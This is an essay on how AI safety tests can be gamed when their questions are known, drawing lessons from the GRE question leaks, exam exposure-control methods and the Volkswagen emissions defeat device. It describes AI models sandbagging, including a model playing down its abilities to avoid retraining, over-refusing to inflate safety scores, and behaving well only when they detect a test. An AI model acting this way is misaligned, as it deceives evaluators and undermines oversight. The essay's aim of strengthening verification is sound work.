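# Overfitting to known AI safety tests, and the case for tests chosen by the verifier

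## What a safety test shows when its questions are known in advance

A behavioural safety test gives an AI model a series of inputs, called probes, and scores what the model does with them. A probe may be a plain request for something harmful, where a refusal counts as the good answer. It may also be an exam question on a hazardous subject such as virology, or a simulated job in which the model has tools, a goal and an opportunity to misbehave. A test suite is a fixed collection of probes together with its scoring rules. The tested party is the developer or state whose model is being tested and which gains from a good result. The verifier is the person, institute or state that needs to learn from the test whether the model is safe.

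Many commonly used safety test suites are fully public, including every question. This lets outsiders repeat a test and check the scoring, but it also lets the tested party prepare, and a model trained on the questions can pass without being safe. The problem is worst between two states that distrust each other, because the tested party may have strong reasons to cheat and the verifier has few other ways to check whether the model is safe.

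### Why states might test each other's models

Researchers who design verification for AI agreements have often started with hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, including satellite images, customs records, whistleblowers and chips that report their own location. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training. Hardware is an attractive starting point because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

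A count of chips is weak evidence of what a model will do, and so are some measurements of the model itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace themselves by common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), replying for the rival laboratory Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and set out its drawbacks. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to be honest and harmless, among other things. Two models with the same loss could therefore respond quite differently to a dangerous request, and a verifier would have to look at their behaviour to tell them apart.

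An international agreement could include tests of each country's AI models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe such tests as a more direct measure of progress than limits on computation, and one that could calm a race by showing each side that the other is moving slowly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a sample rule that would require a state to test its frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them at scale. States may be unwilling to sign such a rule unless compliance can be checked. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point to the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals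 and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that each can check.

Ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments would share testing methods in a planned new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The more one government tells the other about how it tests, the better the other's developers can prepare for those tests.

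Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a test that states could rely on to check each other's models. The verifier has to know that the model under test is the model in use. The developer has to be able to keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret, and the verifier has to be able to do the same with the test prompts. Finally, the test has to measure the property it claims to measure. They regard the first two conditions as narrow technical problems, nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though perhaps not on existing chips. They regard valid measurement as a long scientific task. Baker and colleagues assume a suitable test suite and address only how to run it. Advance knowledge of the questions undermines measurement, and hiding the questions to prevent this adds to what has to stay secret.

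Scher and Thiergart, who support verification, advised in 2024 against relying on evaluations to show that a model follows agreed norms of behaviour. They argued that the techniques of the time could not establish how a model tends to act, and that developers would probably corrupt the evaluations.

### Seen questions and practised questions

A developer can prepare a model for a known test in two ways. One is contamination, where the model's training data includes the test's own questions or answers. The other is test-targeted training, where the developer trains the model for the kind of question in the test without using the questions themselves.

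Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination, because questions that only the verifier has seen can't end up in the training data. But a developer can still train for the test if it knows only the type of question, such as multiple choice or single harmful requests in English. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues treat this as a matter of incentives. They argue that a developer who knows which tasks the evaluator will use has a rational reason to narrow its training to those tasks, and that the problem "persists even with perfect contamination controls".

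The effect can be large, at least on tests of ability. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 56 base models, which have not been tuned as assistants, from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. When all the models trained on the same practice material before being tested again, the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests. For MMLU, that material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, so the older models caught up by practising that type of question.

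Another of their experiments makes it unlikely that the newer models' lead came from memorised answers. On two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers took a model's answer to be the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the same questions were recast as multiple choice, the newer models did better by roughly the same margin as on MMLU, because they were better at the format. These experiments used models of up to 70 billion parameters, now well behind the frontier, and did not measure harmful conduct, so the figures can't be used to estimate how test-targeted training affects a safety score today. However, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and a developer who knows which format the verifier will use can train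 a model on it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reasonably do not call this malpractice. If training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it refuse them everywhere, the model is safer and its higher score does not mislead the verifier. The score is misleading when training raises it but the model improves only on what the test covers. The verifier cannot distinguish these two cases from a score on the known test.

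The usual precautions in published work address contamination but not training aimed at the test. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which presents a safety filter for AI agents, compares the filter's training data with two public suites of agent safety tests and finds no shared runs of ten words or more. That is decent evidence against verbatim copying, but paraphrased questions can pass such checks, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a short survey of the subject. Training material written in the style of the test would pass them too. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a safety patch for models with public weights, goes further. It fits the patch on about 60% of the prompts in each public suite and reports headline scores only on the rest, which it calls held-out. When the tester and the tested party are adversaries, a test should count as held-out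 only if the tested party has neither seen its questions nor trained towards them. The remaining prompts don't meet that standard, because fitting the patch on most of a suite also trains it towards the rest.

Developers can expose a model to test questions by accident, because they collect training text in bulk and public test questions come with it. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) judged that such accidental leakage was likely during pretraining. Exposure can also be partly deliberate. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of the Gemma and Llama 3 models chose their mixtures of training data through extensive trials against benchmarks, so the tests shaped the training even if no test question entered the data.

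An unsafe model that passes because test questions entered its training data by accident misleads the verifier just as badly as one trained on them deliberately. But the motive matters a great deal for the remedy. A developer who wants an honest result can filter the training data and publish its overlap with the test. A dishonest developer will do neither, or will paraphrase the questions first to hide the overlap, and a foreign verifier cannot count on seeing the data.

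### Looking safe and looking weak

On a test of conduct, the tested party wants the model to look well behaved, for example by refusing a harmful request or ignoring a planted temptation. The crudest way to do this is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests along with harmful ones. This can raise a safety score without making the model any better at telling them apart. *Safety Direction Adapter* therefore scores refusals of harmless prompts separately.

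A low score on a test of dangerous capability is reassuring, so a model can game the test by scoring below its real ability, which is called sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that models have done this in experiments. The motive may be the model's own. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes the worry that a system aware of the evaluation will play down its abilities to avoid being retrained or withdrawn. The motive may equally be the developer's, and an agreement to develop AI slowly would strengthen it, since a state that had broken the agreement would need its model to look weak.

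Secret questions probably help less against sandbagging than against faked good conduct. A model can deliberately do badly on a question it has never seen if it recognises the subject, and the subject of a question about pathogens is hard to disguise. Scher and Thiergart write that verification would need proof that a test has drawn out a model's full ability, and that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

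### What a pass is worth

How far a pass should move the verifier depends on a likelihood ratio, the chance that a safe model passes divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. Bayes' rule gives the update:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

In an invented example, a safe model passes each of two tests, one known in advance and one secret, 95% of the time. An unsafe model passes the secret test 30% of the time but the known test 90% of the time, because its developer has prepared it for that test. The verifier starts from even odds that the model is safe.

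| | Known test | Secret test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model passes | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe model passes | 90% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.06 | 3.17 |
| Confidence in safety after a pass | 51% | 76% |
| Confidence in safety after a failure | 33% | 7% |

Passing the known test raises the verifier's confidence that a model is safe by only one percentage point. Safe models pass it as often as they pass the secret test, so it is less informative only because more unsafe models pass. Failing it is still some evidence that a model is unsafe, since everyone could prepare for it.

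It would take more than twenty passes on known tests to provide as much evidence as one pass on the secret test, assuming the results are independent. They are not independent if the same preparation produced them all.

The result in this example depends mostly on the unsafe model's 30% pass rate, and secrecy alone does not guarantee a rate that low. Suppose the verifier hides the questions but the developer knows their type, and practice on that type lets an unsafe model pass 85% of the time. The ratio then falls to 1.12, and a pass leaves confidence that the model is safe at 53%. Only experience with actual tests can show how low hidden questions bring an unsafe model's pass rate.

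### What the remedies ask the parties to trust

Verifiers have four main ways to reduce the number, and they can combine them. One is to use secret probes, which the verifier keeps private until the test. The tested party has to trust that questions it cannot inspect are fair and relevant, and the verifier has to trust that nobody leaks them, including through the tested party's own computers if the model runs there. Special hardware may reduce that last risk. Another is to use adaptive probes, which follow the model's earlier answers towards its weak points. The tested party then has to trust the verifier's judgement and restraint, because no two models face the same test and a hostile verifier might keep what it finds.

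Machine-generated probes are written by a program or another model, in quantities no human team could match. The developer and the verifier both have to trust that the questions are valid and the scoring is right. The verifier also has to trust that the developer hasn't obtained the generator or learned its patterns. Randomly drawn probes come from a large pool whose rules may be public, though the draw is not. Truong and colleagues study when such draws give a developer reason to train broadly. Both sides have to trust the draw, and the verifier also has to trust that the pool is wide enough that a model prepared for all of it would actually be safe.

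For checks on a model already in use, Harack and colleagues suggest that the tested party publish cryptographic fingerprints of its records, called commitments, before the verifier chooses a random sample. The commitments fix the records without revealing them, so the tested party has little opportunity to alter the ones the verifier will pick. This order can reduce the trust that a random draw requires.

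## Standardised examinations and the control of question exposure

Examination boards have dealt with leaked questions for much longer than AI testers have. When they moved tests from paper to computer, they began to reuse questions day after day and had to work out how often a question could appear before later candidates would know it in advance. They call the share of test sessions that include a question its exposure rate.

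### Two leaks from the computerised GRE

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admission test for American graduate schools, run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). In the early 1990s ETS offered the paper version four times a year, with different questions each time. In November 1993 it introduced a computerised version that candidates could take almost any day, which meant reusing questions. According to *ETS and Test Cheating*, an account of later court papers by the advocacy group FairTest, ETS drew on a single pool of questions until September 1994. Two ETS test developers had warned a year before the launch that candidates might each memorise part of the pool and combine what they knew.

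In 1994 the coaching firm Kaplan sent about 20 employees to take ETS's computer-based graduate admissions test once each and memorise as many questions as they could. Together they collected 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan took the results to ETS and said that it had not distributed them. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, pointed out that computer testing was less profitable for coaching firms, so Kaplan had a motive to discredit it. But in a deposition that FairTest quotes, she conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

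ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December 1994 and sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. It also promised more question pools and hundreds of additional questions (*ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995). Kaplan settled in January 1998 for $150,000. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that the judge had by then accepted that some questions reappeared often enough to make cheating possible, a fault ETS had since corrected.

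The larger pools did not prevent a second, much bigger leak. On 6 August 2002 ETS announced that it would suspend the computerised GRE in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Korea from 1 October. ETS said in its press release, which appears in *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice on China's education network CERNET, that candidates had been memorising live questions and posting them with answers on websites. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that the average verbal score had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. These averages include candidates who never saw the websites, so those who used them probably gained more.

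Better teaching was an unlikely explanation for the rise in the country's average. ETS found no similar rise in more than 40 other countries, and deans of American graduate schools had complained that some applicants with high scores had poor English. ETS could therefore compare the scores with those of other candidates and with what the same people could do later. It could not tell which individuals had cheated. John Yopp, an ETS vice president, told The Dartmouth that the schools had stopped believing the scores, which hurt honest applicants as well.

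ETS went back to paper tests in the affected places, offered two test dates the following year, and retired each paper version after one use. Yopp said ETS had found no way to guarantee the security of the electronic test there.

### Why adaptive tests repeat their best questions

Reuse was a bigger problem for the GRE because the computer version was adaptive, meaning that the computer chose each question in light of the candidate's earlier answers. Adaptive tests usually rely on item response theory, a statistical model that places the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In a common version, a candidate of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

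P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. The amount that the answer reveals about the candidate's ability is the question's information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question is most informative when the candidate has an even chance of getting it right. At even odds, a question with a discrimination of 1 yields 0.25 units of information, and one with a discrimination of 2 yields 1 unit. If the candidate has a 95% chance of getting a question right, it yields less than a fifth of the information that a question with the same discrimination yields at even odds.

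The US military's entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, uses this approach. According to *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*, a technical bulletin on the computerised version, the computer starts with an estimate of average ability and looks up the most informative question for that level. After each answer, it revises the estimate and looks up the best remaining question, until the test reaches a fixed length. This makes tests much shorter. In simulations, 15 adaptive questions on word knowledge measured ability slightly more reliably than 35 questions on paper.

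The drawback of adaptive testing is that everyone starts with the same question. The second is one of two, depending on the first answer, and the third is one of at most four. A few highly discriminating questions appear constantly, while much of the bank goes unused. Early designers tried picking the first question at random from the best five, the second from the best four and so on, but the most informative questions were still heavily overexposed.

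### The Sympson–Hetter method

In 1985 the researchers Sympson and Hetter published a way to put a ceiling on every question's exposure rate. The testers do most of the work in simulation, before any real candidate takes the test:

1. They choose a ceiling, r.
2. They simulate a large group of candidates taking the adaptive test and record how often the computer selects each question. This share is P(S).
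3. They give each question a control number, K, which is the probability that the computer will actually use the question once it has selected it. If P(S) is at or below the ceiling, K is 1. Otherwise K = r / P(S).
4. They run the simulation again. Each time the computer selects a question, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is higher than K, the computer sets that question aside for the rest of the candidate's test and tries the next most informative one.
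5. They recalculate every K from the new selection rates and repeat the simulation until the highest exposure rate settles near the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is 20% and the computer selects a certain question for 60% of candidates. The question's K is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third, so the computer gives it to only a third of the candidates for whom it is selected. The rest get a substitute, which raises the substitute's exposure rate, perhaps above 20%, so one round of simulation is not enough.

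For the military's paragraph comprehension test, question exposure was capped at one third. The highest exposure rate fell from 100% in the first simulation to 54% in the second and 41% in the third, then stayed around 36% from the fourth onwards. The cap reduced precision only slightly, although the loss was more noticeable for candidates of average ability.

Limiting how often a question is used overall can still leave it overexposed within some groups. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, cites a simulation in which one very hard question reached only 20% of all candidates but nearly 100% of the most able. The same could happen to a verifier who tests only leading AI models, since they would all tend to draw the same hard probes. Later methods set a separate limit for each level of ability. Kelly notes that ETS was using one such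 method for the GRE in 1999, three years before it had to withdraw the test in East Asia.

### How much two candidates' tests overlap

Exposure rates also determine how much a candidate can learn from a friend who took the test earlier. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, derived a formula for the average share of questions that two candidates have in common. For a bank of N questions and tests of L questions, when many candidates take the test,

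average overlap = (N/L) × variance of the exposure rates + L/N

If a question has exposure rate r, two candidates picked at random both receive it with probability r². Adding up r² over the whole bank gives the expected number of questions they share, and dividing by the test length L gives the expected fraction of the test that overlaps. The exposure rates always add up to L, so their average over the N questions in the bank is fixed at L/N, and only their spread can change the overlap.

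For a bank of 300 questions and a test of 30, N/L is 10 and L/N is 10%. The overlap then depends on how evenly the test uses the bank:

| Use of the 300 questions | Variance of exposure rates | Average overlap | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each appears in 10% of tests | 0 | 10% | 3 |
| 150 appear in 20% of tests, the rest never | 0.01 | 20% | 6 |
| 60 appear in 50% of tests, the rest never | 0.04 | 50% | 15 |
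| The same 30 appear in every test | 0.09 | 100% | 30 |

A ceiling works because it limits the variance. Under the formula, average overlap cannot exceed the highest exposure rate, so a 20% ceiling guarantees that two candidates share no more than six questions on average.

Writing more questions does little to reduce the overlap between tests if the computer keeps choosing the same ones. Chen and colleagues report simulations of a 30-question test in which, without exposure control, two tests shared an average of 37% of their questions with a bank of 360 questions and 34% with a bank of 720. The Sympson–Hetter method reduced the average to about 10% with either bank, but the most similar pair of tests from the smaller bank still shared 60% of their questions.

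### Organised theft, rotation and detection

Average overlap measures how much one candidate can help another, but Kaplan and the websites pooled the memories of many. If the 300 questions in the bank were used perfectly evenly, each test would have a 10% chance of containing any given question. Twenty people with perfect recall would together see about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the bank. The next candidate could already know about 26 of the 30 questions, even though any two tests share only three on average. FairTest quotes an ETS test designer who wrote before the Kaplan affair that "[N]o amount of exposure control" could rule out this kind of organised memorising.

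ETS's own research later supported the warning. *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) found that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially when the thieves took the test soon after a pool came into use. The standard method, which picks the most informative question subject to Sympson–Hetter limits, was the most vulnerable of the three adaptive methods studied. A likely reason is that it restricts the most popular questions without bringing the neglected ones into use. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues describe, 22% of the bank went unused even with these limits.

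Testing bodies can also divide their questions into several pools and rotate them. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, worked out when this protects better than a single large pool, for tests with randomly chosen questions. The benefit depends on how the people memorising questions are spread across the pools. With 3,000 questions in one pool, 20 memorisers see about 18% of them. If the questions are split into ten pools and all 20 memorisers get the same one, they learn 88% of that pool and none of the other nine, so on average only about 9% of a later candidate's test consists of stolen questions. If two memorisers get each pool, they learn 19% of every pool, and rotation is no better than a single pool. Rotation therefore works best when the theft happens within a short period, provided that the testing body retires the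 affected pool before its next use.

Testers decide when to retire a question by looking for signs that candidates have seen it before. *Sequential detection of compromised items* (Choe, Chang and Zhang, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Testers can look for candidates with odd patterns of answers or response times, such as someone who answers hard questions instantly and then fails easy ones. They can also follow each question over time, because a leaked question becomes easier for candidates of the same ability. Both approaches need a reliable record of normal behaviour, and the second also needs a steady stream of candidates. Some candidates will already have benefited from a leak by the time the question's statistics shift.

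### Item response theory in AI safety testing

In 2026 several groups of researchers applied these methods to AI safety tests, mainly to save money and to find out what the tests measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 models on 5,255 probes from eight public test suites. It treated models as candidates and safe responses as correct answers, and estimated each probe's difficulty and discrimination.

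About ten adaptively chosen probes were enough to estimate a model's full score on three of the suites, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, while OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten randomly chosen probes, and the estimated model rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94.

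Models that did well on the first two suites tended to do badly on the third, with correlations between about −0.7 and −0.8. A verifier who used only HarmBench would therefore miss over-refusal.

Even HarmBench alone seems to measure several things. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models and found that a single scale predicted held-out answers considerably worse than separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text. An adaptive test that assumes one scale could draw most of its ten probes from one of these categories and miss a weakness in another. The short tests reproduce the full suite's score efficiently, but they also miss whatever the full suite misses.

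Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also adapted the search for suspicious candidates. They used the word "sandbagging" for a model becoming more cautious because it has been told it is being evaluated, which is closer to faking good conduct. They produced this behaviour with written instructions and tried to detect it from the answers to 196 HarmBench probes. Their first check, called person-fit, measures how probable a pattern of answers is for a model of the estimated ability. A model that refuses subtle harmful requests but complies with blatant ones gets a suspicious score, even if its total looks normal.

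At a threshold that would falsely flag 10% of genuine models, the person-fit check caught 90% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary, stricter one. A second check, which compared the model's estimated ability on 40 probes with its past record, caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind, with about 30 runs per kind.

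The same data can reveal when an operator has swapped one model for another, which is relevant to Scher and Thiergart's condition that the tested model be the one in use. A 40-probe test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one suite. For closely matched pairs, the researchers compared individual answers with a stored set from the claimed model. Using 500 probes for each of 16 online services, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They also found that one service, while keeping the same model name, had changed its answers to 34% of the probes in one suite within two months, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation.

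These are useful checks on a careless operator or a naive model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade detection, and a state that wanted to cheat could train one. Comparing answers with past records also works only if the original record was honest. If a state presents the same doctored model at every inspection, its answers will be consistent. Similar answers show that a service still behaves in the same way, but they do not prove that it is running the same weights.

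### Whether short tests use up their probes faster

The GRE's exposure problem came from asking only the most informative questions to save money, and AI safety tests that do the same could repeat it. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) cut the cost of six safety suites by at least 80% wherever they could closely reproduce the full ranking. The largest saving was 99.9% for AIR-Bench 2024, which leaves fewer than ten of its 5,694 probes. They also propose fixed subsets that testers can reuse for every model, which would give each chosen probe an exposure rate of 100%.

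Adaptive selection is only somewhat better in this respect. In both papers the computer always picks the most informative remaining probe, with no limit on how often a probe is used across tests. If every test starts from the same estimate, the first three probes given to any model come from a set of at most seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that auditors use published difficulty and discrimination figures. Publishing these figures reveals little extra about a public suite, but if a verifier published them for a secret bank and a few of its probes later leaked, the developer would know which of the leaked probes mattered most.

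A verifier could avoid this concentration by selecting probes at random. At 50 probes, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight suites. Drawing 50 probes at random from a bank the size of HarmBench, which had 296 usable probes, would give each one an exposure rate of 17%. This would take five times as many probes as a ten-probe adaptive test, but still far fewer than the whole suite.

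All of this assumes, as the examination boards did, that a candidate remembers only some of the questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast AI tests with the SAT, the American college entrance test, which publishes its design but keeps its questions private. Human candidates have limited memories, but a company that runs a model for outside testers receives every question in full and can log it. It could pool the logs from all its models, as Kaplan pooled its employees' memories, but with nothing forgotten. A 17% exposure rate across all developers gives little assurance if one developer has received the probe and can train its next model on it.

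The safest course against such a developer is to retire every question after one use, as ETS did with its paper tests in 2002. Shorter tests would then make the supply of questions last longer. A reserve of 3,000 probes would last for 60 sessions of 50 random probes, or 300 sessions of ten adaptive ones. However, the adaptive sessions would use up the best probes first, so later tests would need to be longer to be equally precise.

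Adaptive testing creates another problem for a secret bank, because the verifier has to know how difficult each probe is, and how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones, before using it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by sending every probe to models through an online service. Doing the same with a secret bank would disclose it before the first real test. A verifier could instead calibrate the probes on its own computers, using models with public weights. It would then have to assume that probes that work on public models also work on a rival state's model, which it has never been able to study.

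## Volkswagen and the published emissions test

Unlike ETS, which tried to keep its questions secret and failed, car regulators published their emissions test from the start, so every manufacturer knew exactly what a car had to do to pass. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected the test and ran the full pollution controls only during it.

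### The driving cycle

To approve a new model, testers put a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. They run it through a fixed schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle, and measure the exhaust. The American FTP-75 cycle imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles per hour. The rules also fix other conditions, such as laboratory temperature.

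*How They Did It*, an engineering analysis of the Volkswagen software by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that a standard public test cycle lets an independent party run the test openly and fairly. A public cycle also lets a manufacturer build a car that behaves differently during the test, which the industry calls cycle beating.

Diesel manufacturers had a strong motive to cheat on emissions tests. Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but creates more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard required 120,000. Running the engine cleanly only during tests made the filter last longer.

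### How the software recognised a test

The EPA's notice of violation describes a software "switch" that monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the EPA's finding that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". Volkswagen called the engine settings for the test the "dyno calibration" and those for all other driving the "road calibration". On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

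Contag and colleagues worked out how the switch operated from the engine software and technical documents from its supplier, Bosch, which called the switch the "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software treated the drive as a test if temperatures and air pressure were within very broad limits. It then tracked the distance travelled over time and compared it with stored upper and lower limits for each known driving cycle. If the distance went outside the limits for one cycle, the software ruled that cycle out. Once it had ruled out every cycle, it switched to the road settings.

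The safe choice for Volkswagen was to have the software treat every trip as a test at first. If the software misclassified a test as an ordinary trip, the regulator would see the car's real emissions. The opposite error meant that the car ran cleanly for a while, with some extra wear.

The method was widespread in Volkswagen's cars. Contag and colleagues analysed 924 versions of engine software for the group's brands and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406. General Motors used a cruder version from 1991 to 1995, when it sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, because regulators tested cars with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine.

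### The road tests that exposed the gap

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small university project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) measured the exhaust of three diesel cars with a portable analyser, the Horiba OBS-2200. They tested the cars on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. The researchers identified the cars only by letter, but two were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, and the third was a BMW.

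On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW met the limit except on the hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. But in the FTP-75 test at the California regulator's laboratory, the Jetta emitted only about half the limit and the Passat a little over a third. The road tests should have been easier in one respect, because they began with warm engines, and engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides when cold.

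On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged about six times the limit. The car met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so a tester who measured only those stretches would have missed the excess emissions.

The results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, and the company did not admit it for another 16 months. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reports that regulators confronted Volkswagen in May 2014. The company recalled cars late that year, with little improvement. It admitted cheating only after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

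Meanwhile, Volkswagen made its software better at telling tests from road driving. It told customers that a 2014 software update was a repair, but according to the US indictment, the update added the steering angle to the signs the software used to detect a test (The Truth About Cars, *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB*, 2016). Contag and colleagues found this check in four versions of the Passat's software from December 2014. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software could rule out a test, because a car on rollers doesn't need steering.

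The steering check allowed Volkswagen to use much looser limits on distance without mistaking too many ordinary trips for tests. One pair of limits in the new software was wide enough to fit ten known test cycles, including versions of the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which the European Union did not introduce until 2017. Replacing one published cycle with another might therefore not have caught these cars.

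Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. About 590,000 of the 11 million cars worldwide were in the United States.

### Tuning a car to the test without a switch

A manufacturer can also do well on a known test cycle without software that detects it, by making the car as clean or efficient as possible at the cycle's speeds and loads and neglecting others. This is often legal and resembles test-targeted training, whereas the Volkswagen switch resembles an AI model that recognises a test and behaves well only then.

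Some cases are hard to classify. Contag and colleagues found that the diesel Fiat 500X cleared its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. The software did not check for any particular test cycle, but the Bosch documents call its two modes "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had said publicly that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test.

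Large gaps between laboratory and road emissions were common across the industry. After the Volkswagen case, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to a University of Michigan article, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. These manufacturers claimed legal exemptions, such as the one that lets a car reduce its pollution controls to prevent engine damage, and did not hide what their software did.

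European regulators also knew about the gap. A year before the scandal, ICCT (2014) published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars over 6,400 km. All but one of the parties that supplied its European data belonged to the working group on the EU's future road test.

A similar gap in carbon dioxide emissions grew while the test stayed the same. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that new European cars emitted about 4% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official laboratory test in 2001, and about 37% more in 2016. In 2009, the EU set binding carbon dioxide standards based on that test. The figures do not separate the effect of tuning cars to the test from other causes, such as changes in how people drive, but those other causes are unlikely to explain most of a ninefold increase.

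### Unannounced cycles and tests on the road

The EPA already had the power to use other tests. Each year it also checked a few dozen cars already in use, some chosen at random. But it ran those checks in its laboratory, where the software could recognise a test, so picking the cars at random did not help.

On 25 September 2015, a week after the notice of violation, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any car with additional driving cycles and conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use, but did not say which ones. Manufacturers could therefore no longer assume that passing the published cycle would be enough. EPA also warned that approval might take longer and reminded manufacturers that they had to supply cars from normal production on request.

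On 2 November the EPA accused Volkswagen of also using a defeat device in its 3-litre diesels, which emitted up to nine times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company then told the agency that the device had been in all its American 3-litre models since 2009, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The timing suggests that the wider screening helped to find the device.

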